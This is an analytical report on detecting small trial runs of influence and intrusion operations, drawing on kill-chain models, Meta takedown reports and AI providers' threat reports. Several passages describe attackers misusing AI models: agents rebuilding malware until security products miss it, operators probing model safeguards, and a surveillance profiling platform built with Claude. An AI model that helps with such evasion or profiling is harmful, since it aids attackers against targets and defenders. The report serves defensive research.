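# Detecting small pilot misuse campaigns before AI-enabled operations scale

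## What counts as a pilot, and who can see one

A pilot is a deliberate trial of a method on a small number of real targets, audiences or systems before wider use. The security firm Kroll reports in *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) that the Clop extortion group was probably testing a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit Transfer as early as July 2021, by running commands on some organisations' servers and retrieving the number that identifies each customer. Over one weekend in late May 2023, the group used the same flaw to steal data in bulk from the program's users.

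Trials of this kind interest defenders in both influence operations research and computer security. Influence operations are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In computer security, the concern is intrusion, meaning unauthorised entry into a computer system. Operations in both fields can scale by adding targets, accounts or output, or by reaching a larger audience, and AI models make some of that growth easier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that in most of the intrusions it described, the AI carried out or coordinated the work itself, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked it questions. Defenders who spot a trial gain time before the operation grows, but only if they can tell it apart from several things that resemble it.

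### Preparation, probing and operations that stayed small

Preparation means building what an operation needs, such as accounts, websites, code or target lists, without using it on anyone. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts, began in 2013 by renting offices in Saint Petersburg (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023). Their paper, *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, groups this with steps such as registering web domains and acquiring email addresses, none of which reaches a target by itself.

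Probing means testing what a target or a defence will allow. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. An attacker who scans systems learns which ones respond and what software they run, but has not yet tried the attack method on them. People also probe AI models by sending requests to find out which ones the safeguards stop. Anthropic reports that persistent attackers do this continuously.

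Some operations stayed small. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts of Chinese origin that tried to turn Americans against the building of AI data centres. OpenAI described the operators as "testing narratives" and found no meaningful spread beyond their own accounts. Outsiders can't tell whether a campaign that didn't spread was meant as a trial or as the real thing, so the word "testing" isn't enough to show that this was a pilot.

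A pilot is therefore distinguished partly by intent, which is hard to establish even in the MOVEit case. Urgent Communications' *Cl0P gang sat on exploit for MOVEit flaw for nearly two years* quotes an interview in which Scott Downie of Kroll compared the early activity to turning a doorknob, seeing it turn and walking away. He added that the group may have been identifying potential targets, which would make the activity closer to probing. The best evidence for a trial is that the traffic of mid-May 2023, just before the mass theft, repeated what Kroll found in logs from April 2022, but nobody could have made that comparison in 2022.

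Every later count depends on how a pilot is defined. If preparation counts as a pilot, nearly all large operations began with one, because no operation runs without accounts or tools. If every scan counts, the share of pilots that led to something larger falls towards zero. If every small operation counts, the figures include plain failures as trials that a defender might have cut short. Two analysts using different definitions could therefore study the same cases and reach opposite conclusions about whether pilots are worth looking for.

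### Trials in the analysts' models

Most thinking about early detection goes back to the kill chain, a model of an operation as a sequence of stages, each of which gives the defender a chance to detect or stop it. The phrase comes from American military targeting doctrine. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied it to the intrusions that they handled at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and they divided an intrusion into seven stages:

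1. Reconnaissance: the attacker selects targets and gathers information such as email addresses.
2. Weaponization: the attacker joins remote-control malware to an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in something deliverable, often a document.
3. Delivery: the document reaches the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs.
5. Installation: the code leaves a backdoor on the machine.
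6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the attacker's server, and a person can now type commands inside the network.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what he came for, usually the theft of data.

An attack fails if the defender blocks any one of its stages. Hutchins and colleagues add that attackers who return repeatedly must reuse tools and servers to keep their costs down, so "any repetition by the adversary is a liability". Each attempt leaves observable signs, called indicators, such as a sender's address or the encryption in a malicious file, and the defender can look for them next time.

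Their example is a series of three emails in March 2009. On 3 March, five Lockheed Martin employees received a message that impersonated a real employee of an aeronautics institute and carried a PDF exploiting a known but unpatched flaw in Adobe's software. A second message came the next day from the same address, with a different subject and recipients but the same malware. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated. It had a new sender, a blank body, a slideshow about celebrities without make-up, and an exploit for a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor any defender knew about (a zero-day). The analysts still caught it because the sender had connected through the same internet address as in the second attempt, and the installer and backdoor were identical to the earlier ones.

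As far as the account shows, each of the three emails was a full attempt, not a pilot. The same reasoning applies to pilots, because a trial with an operation's real tools gives the defender a sample of them, but only under two conditions. First, the defenders facing the main wave need the evidence from the pilot. All three emails went to one company, whose analysts kept their notes, whereas a pilot may hit one organisation and the main wave a hundred others. Second, defenders must adapt faster than the attacker, since Hutchins and colleagues claim an advantage for them only in that case. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild it until none did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", outpace new detections. However, rebuilding a file does not by itself change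 the servers or habits behind it, and in 2009 a reused internet address helped give the attackers away.

None of Lockheed Martin's seven stages is a trial. Eric Hutchins and Ben Nimmo added one, testing platform defences, when they adapted the model to online operations of all kinds, from scams to election interference, drawing on cases that Meta's investigators handle. Their ten phases are acquiring assets, disguising assets, gathering information, coordinating and planning, testing platform defences, evading detection, indiscriminate engagement, targeted engagement, compromising assets, and enabling longevity. Their chain starts earlier than Lockheed Martin's because an operator who wants to study targets on social media first needs an internet address, an email account or phone number, and usually a disguised profile.

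In the fifth phase, testing platform defences, operators send out material that breaks the rules to varying degrees and watch what the platform catches. Nimmo and Hutchins also include the Russian military intelligence officers who sent test phishing emails before they attacked Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, and hackers who upload their own malware to a public antivirus site. Much of this is probing, in which operators test a filter. Some of the examples, such as operators sending phishing links to their own accounts, involve no real target.

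DISARM, a shared catalogue of influence operation methods, describes something closer to a pilot in the strict sense. *P03*, its section on carrying out an operation, includes a stage called "Conduct Pump Priming", in which operators release content on a small, targeted scale before the next stage, general release, to prepare for that release and refine the message. Under pump priming, the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0020*, "Trial Content", describes repeatedly testing messages, for instance by comparing how many people respond to two versions of a headline. But pump priming also includes small releases that aren't meant to test anything, such as planting a story on an obscure site so that others can cite it later.

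A model that includes a trial stage shows that analysts expect trials, but not how often they happen. Nimmo and Hutchins state that the phases are modular and that not every operator goes through each one, and their case studies support this. For the 2016 Russian hack and leak, they list tests of whether malware could connect to the target and whether data could be compressed and taken out. For PeaceData, a fake news site that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, they list no testing. The DISARM Foundation's *Report March 2026* (2026) calls the framework a checklist of behaviours "commonly seen" in influence operations, but the incident table is empty in a July 2025 copy of the Trial Content entry, perhaps only because nobody has filled it in.

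Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues that the kill chain shapes how security professionals construct threats as well as how they respond to them. An analyst whose framework includes a "testing" stage will tend to find activity that seems to fit it. Analysts can also miss behaviour that their framework has no category for. In June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, complained that ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, had no entries for attacks that an AI agent directs by itself. MITRE, which publishes ATT&CK, added a set of AI-enabled techniques that October, according to its *Updates* (2026).

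It is also hard to establish that a small release was a pilot. Nimmo and Hutchins restrict their model to what an investigator can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, and they exclude an operation's strategic goal because investigators can only hypothesise about it. Investigators can often only hypothesise, too, about whether a small release was a rehearsal for a larger one.

### Why an attacker would run a pilot, and why not

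Operators have reason to run a pilot when they are unsure what will work. An influence operator cannot easily predict what people will read. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was the main cause. If so, the operator learns less from a trial than one might suppose, because a slogan that fails on an obscure account may succeed on a popular one. For an intruder, an exploit that works in the laboratory may fail on other people's servers, and he may not know whose server he has reached. Clop could identify the servers' owners from the customer numbers it collected. Kroll also inferred from the pace of the commands that a person probably typed them in 2021 and a tool ran them by 2022, so the group seems to have improved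 its method between trials.

But a trial on a real system leaves traces that someone may notice, and a zero-day loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of it. The maker may also fix the flaw for unrelated reasons while the attacker waits. Clop took both risks for almost two years and still carried out a famous theft. Its success is weak evidence of how such trials usually turn out, because a group that lost its exploit to a patch and gave up would have left no theft for anyone to investigate.

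Some attackers have no time for a trial. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit newly patched flaws before the owners of affected systems install the patch. A week of testing would give more owners time to install it. One breach of a software company went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, the intruders started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

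Other operators lose little if a campaign fails, so they can skip the pilot. Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, posted videos from large numbers of accounts, often without even a hashtag to attract readers, which Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray". If fake accounts cost next to nothing, an operator can launch at full size without a trial first. An attacker can also test in private. The Russian-linked group's agents refined its malware until security products no longer detected it, before staging it for live use. Automated tests like these could plausibly replace some trials on real targets, which would leave defenders with fewer pilots to find.

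### What each observer sees

A social media company can see technical details of the accounts on its own service, such as their IP addresses, email addresses and posting times. Independent researchers who work from public material see less of this, but they can follow an operation's behaviour across many services. Nimmo and Hutchins stress that no single team has all the insight. A platform's staff may therefore notice a message trial as a cluster of odd accounts but miss its connection to a website or chat group elsewhere.

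An AI provider, a company that runs an AI model for others, can see earlier stages of an operation because its customers type their plans and drafts into the model. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used a model to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used one to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most of what the provider saw was therefore preparation. The balance shifted somewhat between the first and second halves of the year. Capability development became 12% less frequent, and listing the accounts inside a target system, which implies that the attacker is already in, became 8.9% more frequent. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so its percentages do not describe misuse in general.

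The provider often cannot tell whether anyone used the malware. Guru and colleagues designed their risk score to account for this. The score adds the threat that the actor poses, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact, whereas traditional formulas multiply their elements. Multiplication would give a score of zero to an actor who has built working malware but has no known victim, and Guru and colleagues want to catch such cases early.

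The other gap in what providers can see appears when a customer moves to another model. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI saw the plan and some of the later reports, but nothing in between. Jacob Klein of Anthropic likewise told reporters that some actors moved to open-source models after enforcement made Claude too troublesome, and the government of Mali ended up running its surveillance platform locally on other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In June 2025, Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) predicted that within a year attackers would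 run their models locally and providers would no longer be able to observe them. Providers do see less now, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still finding large operations on their own services in 2026.

The attacked organisation has the most direct evidence of an intrusion trial in its own logs, but is badly placed to interpret it. On 22 May 2023, five days before the mass theft, one internet address queried the MOVEit servers of several organisations within 22 minutes. Each organisation's logs would have shown a few unremarkable lines from an unfamiliar address. Kroll saw the pattern because it was investigating for many clients at once, and by then the data had been stolen. The lead time, the interval between the first indicator and the larger operation, was about 22 months, but investigators identified it only after the theft.

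Internet-wide sensors, by contrast, are good at picking up broad probing. Researchers connect these machines to the network with no real service behind them, so almost everything that reaches them is a scan or an attack. But a trial on a few chosen organisations may never touch a sensor, and the sensors record nothing that happens on social media.

### How far an operation has spread, and how early is early

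Analysts usually measure an influence operation's spread on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo introduced in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020). They can assign a category from public evidence while the operation is still running.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
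| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

Low scores are common in AI companies' reports. None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI disclosed, in May 2024, scored above 2, as Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted. A low score could mean that an operation is a pilot, that it failed, or that it never sought a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits poorly where fake personas build relationships inside a community. Anthropic had made a similar point in April 2025 about an influence-for-hire service that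 it found on Claude.

The scale also ignores how much the operators have built, so removing an operation "early" can mean removing it before it has an audience or before its operators have built much. The Chinese effort that OpenAI glimpsed through its user's status reports had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Any single campaign from that effort might begin with no readers, and a company that removed it on its first day would be acting before an audience had formed but years after the operators began building.

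A pilot comes after the operators have built at least one working version of the method, but before they have gained an audience or stolen at scale. A defender who wants to step in sooner has to act on preparation or probing, and will raise more false alarms because much of what looks like preparation never turns into an attack.

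## Reports on influence operations removed from social media

A takedown report is a company's published description of an operation whose accounts it removed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has issued such reports since 2017. They usually give the number of accounts and followers in each network, the amount spent on advertising and the countries targeted. Meta explained in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026) that it selects which scams and other harms to write about but aims to cover every influence network it disrupts.

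If influence operators often ran pilots, Meta should have interrupted some of them. Seven of its reports, published between May 2024 and August 2026, describe 43 networks. Meta calls none of them a trial, although several look like trials at first.

### Networks that look like pilots

The network with the smallest following was Russian and aimed at Moldova. It consisted of five Facebook accounts, two Pages (public profiles for organisations or brands) and three Groups. According to Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), about 146 accounts followed the Pages and the operators spent around $24 on ads. A network this small could be a test of whether ads would get past Meta, a campaign that Meta caught in its first week, or one that its operators had abandoned. Meta doesn't say when the network began or whether anything larger followed.

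A network from Benin more closely resembled a pilot. Its operators mostly posed as French people and criticised President Macron, but one Page promoted a copy of Kamala Harris's campaign website to Americans. The Page had one follower when Meta removed it, according to Meta's February *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). A cautious operator might well enter a new country with one Page and a few ads. But nothing in Meta's account shows that the operators planned to do more in the United States if the Page did well, and a copy of a campaign website has little use after the election.

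The French part of the same operation shows how operators can learn without running a trial. At first, people in Benin ran the Pages from their real accounts, and Meta quickly took them down. The operators then switched to fake and hijacked accounts and hid their location better. A network run by people linked to the youth wing of Croatia's ruling party attracted hardly any followers to its own Pages, so it turned to commenting on other people's, as Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) report in Meta's May *Adversarial Threat Report*. In hindsight, both first attempts worked as trials, but the operators seem to have intended them as real campaigns.

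One Russian network began with a single Facebook Page for an invented group, the Ukrainian European Front. Meta's automated systems disabled the Page the day it appeared. The operators created another a few days later and lost that too. Around then, a Polish news site ran the first article about the Front, and a handful of other outlets, mostly Ukrainian, picked it up. By the time Meta removed the whole network, it had 43 accounts, 85 Pages and about 32,000 followers, some of them fake, according to *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Torrey and colleagues, August 2024). The first Page may look like a pilot mainly because a larger network followed it. The operators made the second Page to replace the first, and a Page that lasts less than a day reveals little about what an audience likes.

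Meta's most detailed account of catching an operation early describes an Iranian network that it removed in the last quarter of 2025. The network had 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two Pages, and Meta described it as "caught in its infancy". The operators had built "creator" personas with jobs and backstories, including an American political scientist with a PhD, to post original material, and simpler "amplifier" personas to like and share it. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram profiles, but real users hardly engaged with them.

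Yet Meta believes that the operation behind the Instagram activity began in 2024 on X, where dozens of invented Americans shared one another's posts. An earlier and smaller part on Meta's apps had addressed Iraqis in Arabic. The activity on X could be called a pilot for Instagram, or the Iraqi part a pilot for the United States. But Meta describes the Instagram activity as an expansion of a well-established operation, and the operators may simply have added a platform. They came back quickly after the removal and put less work into each persona. Some of the new accounts posed as Americans but stayed mostly inactive, probably in reserve.

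An influence operation can start quietly for reasons other than testing. David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, told reporters in March 2026 that such operations "often try to build credibility first" (The Record, 2026). Before Hungary's 2026 election, a Russian network used Pages it had created months earlier and filled with genuine news. Another network, run from France and Spain, bought patriotic but non-political ads to gain followers in France and several African countries before showing them political posts. Real people saw the early material in both cases, so it was more than preparation in the strict sense, but the operators were using it to build an audience and a reputation rather than to test a message.

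Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes the closest case to a trial with measured results. ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, worked with a Russian public relations firm on a network of 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, three Groups and 14 Instagram accounts. In the United States, the network placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that publish for payment. At the same time, it distributed surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively. Operators could use such answers to decide whether to expand. However, the network also used surveys as propaganda, asking leading questions and then advertising the results as trustworthy statistics. Meta doesn't report what the operators did with the American answers.

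An internal plan or a former employee could establish what the operators intended. Meta cites neither as evidence of a trial in any of the 43 cases, although it sometimes knows how operators talk about their work. For example, the people behind an Israeli network used the name "Mother-Child" for their practice of boosting main accounts with clusters of automated ones.

### Doppelganger's changing targets

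Doppelganger is a Russian operation built around websites that imitate real news outlets, mainly to weaken support for Ukraine. Meta first reported on it in 2022 and later attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura National Technology and the Social Design Agency. Meta has tracked Doppelganger for four years, which makes it easier than with most operations to check whether small efforts came before large ones.

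Over the first two years, most of Doppelganger's activity on Meta's apps concerned Ukraine, Germany, France, the United States and Israel, and to a lesser extent Italy and Poland. Franklin and colleagues also saw it occasionally target other countries for short periods. These attempts look like market tests, and some went well by Doppelganger's standards. Its five best-performing ads targeted Algeria, Pakistan, India, Poland and Venezuela.

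Whatever the purpose of Doppelganger's excursions into other countries, good results there don't seem to have led to growth, at least on Meta's apps. Meta reported in February 2025 that the operators had paused their targeting of the United States, Ukraine and Poland in mid-November 2024 and kept targeting Germany, France and Israel, with only isolated attempts elsewhere. A company testing new markets would normally follow up where it did best, but these contractors may have had little freedom to do so, since their clients wanted to influence particular countries.

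In late January 2026, Doppelganger's activity on Meta's apps stopped for more than a month. It came back in March with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta detected the new ads and removed the accounts before the vote. By late May the operators had resumed targeting France and Germany but not Israel. The election explains the timing better than a pilot test does, and the operators had used the same tactics since late 2024.

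The companies behind Doppelganger also started several smaller campaigns. One, by the Social Design Agency, targeted Ukraine and the European Union with ten Facebook accounts, four Instagram accounts and seven Pages that had about 1,300 followers in total. Meta thinks that years of removals pushed the operators into spreading their work across smaller efforts. If so, the small campaigns grew out of the large one, the reverse of what the pilot model predicts. An analyst who found the Social Design Agency's network without knowing its history could easily mistake it for a pilot.

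Doppelganger's operators clearly tested Meta's defences. Franklin and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the operation was "actively testing ways to avoid detection". In one case the operators submitted the same text about wine and stress several times with different pictures, probably made with AI. Meta caught most of the ads before they ran or within hours. The operators stopped posting links to their fake news sites on Meta's apps in April 2024, resumed at a much lower rate after May, and had stopped again by the end of the year. Meta attributes the second stop to its blocking of the sites. The operators kept posting such links elsewhere on the internet.

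### What the 43 descriptions contain

The count below, based on what Meta states about each network, helps show how typical these cases are. It covers reports on removals since January 2024, including Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), published in May. It treats each influence network with its own list of removed accounts as one case. It excludes updates on older operations, so it leaves out Doppelganger's main campaign but includes the smaller campaigns described separately.

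A network counts as caught before it had an audience only if Meta says so in its description of the network. It has a start date if Meta gives at least the year the operation began. It counts as a trial if Meta describes the operators testing a method on a few real people. The last three columns show who first drew attention to the network.

| Report | Networks | Caught before an audience | Start date | Trial | Meta noticed first | Outsider noticed first | Not stated |
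|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin and colleagues, May 2024 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Franklin and colleagues, August 2024 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta, February 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta, May 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta, December 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta, March 2026 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta, August 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
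| Total | 43 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 15 |

The table leaves out an eighth report, from December 2024. Meta says in the report's summary that it removed all five operations before they could build authentic audiences. Including them would raise the total for early removals from 12 of 43 to 17 of 48. The table doesn't count the Ukrainian European Front, a borderline case, as an early removal. Meta says the network failed to gain traction in the short time it was active.

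The zero in the trial column is weak evidence that operators don't run pilots. Meta's descriptions are often only a few paragraphs long and concentrate on who ran a network and what it posted. Investigators may also see a trial without recognising it. However, Meta sorts its indicators by the phases of Nimmo and Hutchins's kill chain, which include testing platform defences, so investigators had a place to record at least one kind of testing. The indicator lists for eight of the networks, including all three from May 2025, have no entry under that phase.

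A network caught "before it built an authentic audience" can still be large, as some of the 12 networks were. One in Romania had 658 Facebook accounts and had spent about $177,000 on ads. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan and Turkey had about 44,000 accounts following its Pages and about 63,000 following its Instagram profiles. In Ghana, a network that supported the governing party's candidate had some 880,000 Instagram followers, but most were outside the country, and Meta suspected that the operators had inflated the number. Meta's phrase therefore describes whether real people were paying attention, not how much the operators had built or spent.

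The phrase also became much rarer. Meta used it or something close to it for 11 of the 18 networks in the first four reports and for only one of the 25 in the last three. The drop began when Meta introduced a new report format in December 2025, so it may not mean that Meta had become slower to detect networks. In that report, Meta didn't apply the phrase even to the Moldovan network with 146 followers, though it wrote in a general passage about AI that it still detects operations early in their development.

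The March 2026 report, which covers removals in the last quarter of 2025, gives start dates for four operations. A Russian network aimed at African countries began in August 2025, so Meta removed it within about five months. Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, had run another network since early 2025. A third, aimed at Azerbaijan, had been active since 2022. The fourth, the Iranian operation, began on X in 2024. Meta described it as being in its infancy, although the African network was younger. Meta doesn't say when it saw the first indicator in any of these cases, so outsiders can't calculate a lead time.

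### Signs that gave networks away

Meta's reports are more informative about indicators, and some of the clearest appear below. Two of these come from outside the 43 networks, one from a stock of accounts for scams and the other from Endless Mayfly, an Iranian operation that Meta has traced back to 2013.

| Indicator | Where it appeared | When it appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts created in bursts, with names that native speakers would be unlikely to use | 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created mainly in Pakistan | Before use | Meta, August 2026 |
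| Dormant Pages that all change their names at once | Russian network aimed at Hungary | Just before launch | Meta, August 2026 |
| A Page that suddenly switches to another language | Pages hijacked by Doppelganger | Around the takeover | Franklin and colleagues, August 2024 |
| The same or nearly the same ad from apparently separate people, often within two days | Freelancers in Africa, probably working for Russians | During the campaign | Meta, December 2025 |
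| Identical posts from different accounts in quick succession | Network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria | During the campaign | Meta, August 2026 |
| Posting in regular shifts, with less on Fridays | Network in Bangladesh | During the campaign | Franklin and colleagues, May 2024 |
| Many websites moving to new servers together | Endless Mayfly | Between campaigns | Meta, December 2025 |

Most of these signs come from coordination and get stronger as a network grows. Two hundred accounts that post the same sentence within a minute stand out, but a pilot with one Page and three accounts may produce nothing to compare. Dormant accounts are even harder to detect because they post little or nothing. Meta found the 575,000 accounts partly through their names and partly through signs present at registration. It believes one group made the accounts and another was probably going to use them.

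The accounts from Pakistan were meant for fraud, but influence operators buy from similar suppliers. Meta thinks some of the profiles in the network run from France and Spain came from account farms, which make fake accounts in bulk. Removing such accounts early could therefore hinder influence operations as well as fraud, though it is hard to tell from the accounts who would have bought them or for what.

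A platform can sometimes catch a single account or Page, as Meta did on the Ukrainian European Front's first day. Franklin and colleagues don't explain how Meta detected that Page. The wider investigation began after journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* contacted Meta about part of the network, not because of the automated removal. Early detection can therefore lead to the removal of the first visible part of an operation without revealing the rest.

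The reports also can't show how reliable the indicators are, because they describe networks that Meta had already judged deceptive. Volunteers in a real campaign may also post identical messages, and a real company may rename several Pages on the same day. To calculate precision, one would need to know how often each indicator led investigators to innocent accounts.

### Who noticed first

Meta says its own investigations found 20 of the 43 networks. Outsiders provided the first lead for eight, and Meta doesn't say how the other 15 were found. Four of the eight outside leads came from other technology companies. OpenAI supplied two, about the Ghanaian network and a Russian one that had invented a think tank. Google supplied one, and the other came from a company Meta doesn't name. The remaining four leads came from *Le Monde*, the FBI, the Croatian campaign group Gong and the Atlantic Council's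 Digital Forensic Research Lab.

Meta's work and outsiders' work overlapped more than these numbers show. Public research by the Israel Democracy Institute helped Meta analyse an Iranian network that Meta's own staff had found, and reporting by the French government agency VIGINUM helped with the freelancers in Africa. In Georgia, Meta found a Russian network while checking whether an earlier, simpler one reported by a local non-profit had returned. Ordinary users also left comments under Doppelganger's ads calling the ads Russian propaganda, but Meta doesn't say those comments started an investigation.

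Outside leads often concerned only a small part of a network. The FBI's tip, for instance, covered only a portion of the activity, but it led Meta to two separate groups of accounts, one run from Sri Lanka and the other from Nepal, with about 23,000 Page followers and $41,000 in advertising. A few suspicious accounts may be a pilot, but they may equally be the visible part of an operation already running at full size, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

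Evidence about first leads has become scarcer. In the table's four reports up to May 2025, Meta explained how it had found all 18 networks. In the next three, it did so for only 10 of 25. Meta has also moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports, according to its list of them, so outsiders learn about some networks later.

Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. Meta gives vetted researchers access to posts from networks it has removed, but other researchers have to rely on whatever someone saved beforehand. In May 2024, Franklin and colleagues recommended that platforms make their political ad libraries searchable for the terms Doppelganger used and let researchers see the content of removed political ads. Such records would be especially useful for studying pilots, because a few ads that ran for a day are easy to miss and may become interesting only when a larger campaign repeats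 them.

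## AI companies' reports on influence and surveillance operations

AI providers can see an operation's drafts before any posts go up. Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that this "often lets us disrupt an operation before it gets off the ground". If so, we would expect AI providers to have interrupted more pilots than Meta has. Anthropic describes one surveillance platform as caught in its pilot stage, but most of the other operations that it and OpenAI reported in 2026 had already reached the public.

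### What a provider sees, and where its view ends

Operators ask models for help with much more than writing posts. One ChatGPT user worked for Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI found that this user had the model translate a list of services Rybar could sell and edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. In another operation, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a user in Pakistan pasted in instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. A social media platform would have seen the accounts but not these instructions.

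A provider sees this material only if the operator types it in. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had done most of the planning offline, and an operator in Kenya had decided on the political message before asking Claude for wording. Some operators never use a provider. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* found that CopyCop, a Russian network of websites, generates its text with modified Llama 3 models that it runs itself.

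Once an operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it and relies on public research and data from other companies. A company can also search the internet for text that its model produced. OpenAI did this with seven tweets that the Rybar user generated from a single prompt, and found six of them on six different X accounts. An exact search can miss text that an operator edits before posting, and it cannot find text shared privately.

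Providers can therefore be unsure about basic facts. An operator whom Anthropic linked to United Arab Emirates officials used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview describes ghost-written testimony as delivered in a live session, but its account of the case says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Finding a plan also doesn't establish that anyone carried it out. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched Rybar's proposals, which may have been unsuccessful sales pitches.

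### A surveillance platform in its pilot stage

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that someone was using to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic believes the user was, or worked for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The likely customers were Arabic speakers in the Gulf.

The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for every answer. The platform used six demographic groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. It also sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government. The results went into briefings written in formal Arabic and styled as government documents. The briefings broke down public sentiment by Gulf nationality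 and recommended counternarratives.

Separately, the user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and thinks the user was building a stock for later use.

Anthropic bases its account of what would have come later on a 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, which found an S2T brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure described fake accounts that would infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect lists of their members. The customer could then phish people and break into their devices. Anthropic says it identified the activity "in its pilot stage" and found no evidence that anyone had used these later steps on real targets before the ban.

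The case only partly fits the strict meaning of a pilot. The user seems to have run the classifier on real people's posts, which goes beyond preparation, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people the user profiled or whether a customer received the results. The synthetic accounts look like preparation, though their purpose is uncertain. Anthropic describes the accounts it lists as part of a "synthetic training corpus", so at least some may have been made-up data for the classifier rather than accounts for approaching people.

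S2T was also selling surveillance at least three years before the ban, if the brochure and the Claude account belong to the same company. The pilot may have been testing a new AI-based version or serving new customers, and the company may have carried out the later steps elsewhere with other tools, where Anthropic couldn't see them. Anthropic doesn't say when the account was opened, what first drew attention to it or whether the work continued after June, so outsiders can't calculate a lead time. Still, this is the clearest case in either company's 2026 reports of a provider acting while the operators were still building.

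### The LKM network and the date of its ban

The same report describes another operation as disrupted early, but at a very different stage. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles. The sites addressed readers on six continents, especially in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Because the sites took different political sides in different places, Anthropic believes LKM was selling influence, though Anthropic couldn't identify the customers.

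The operators registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and created most of the commenting accounts in June and July. They used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

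Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination on that day. This wording could mean that its staff noticed the burst as it happened or that they found it later from the articles' timestamps. The burst was also visible on the open web to anyone watching several of the sites. The provider could add the connection to a single customer, which investigators made through the hosting that all the sites shared.

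Anthropic gives no date for the ban, but its report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the ban came at least 81 days, and possibly almost a year, after the burst. By then most of the commenting accounts were at least four months old.

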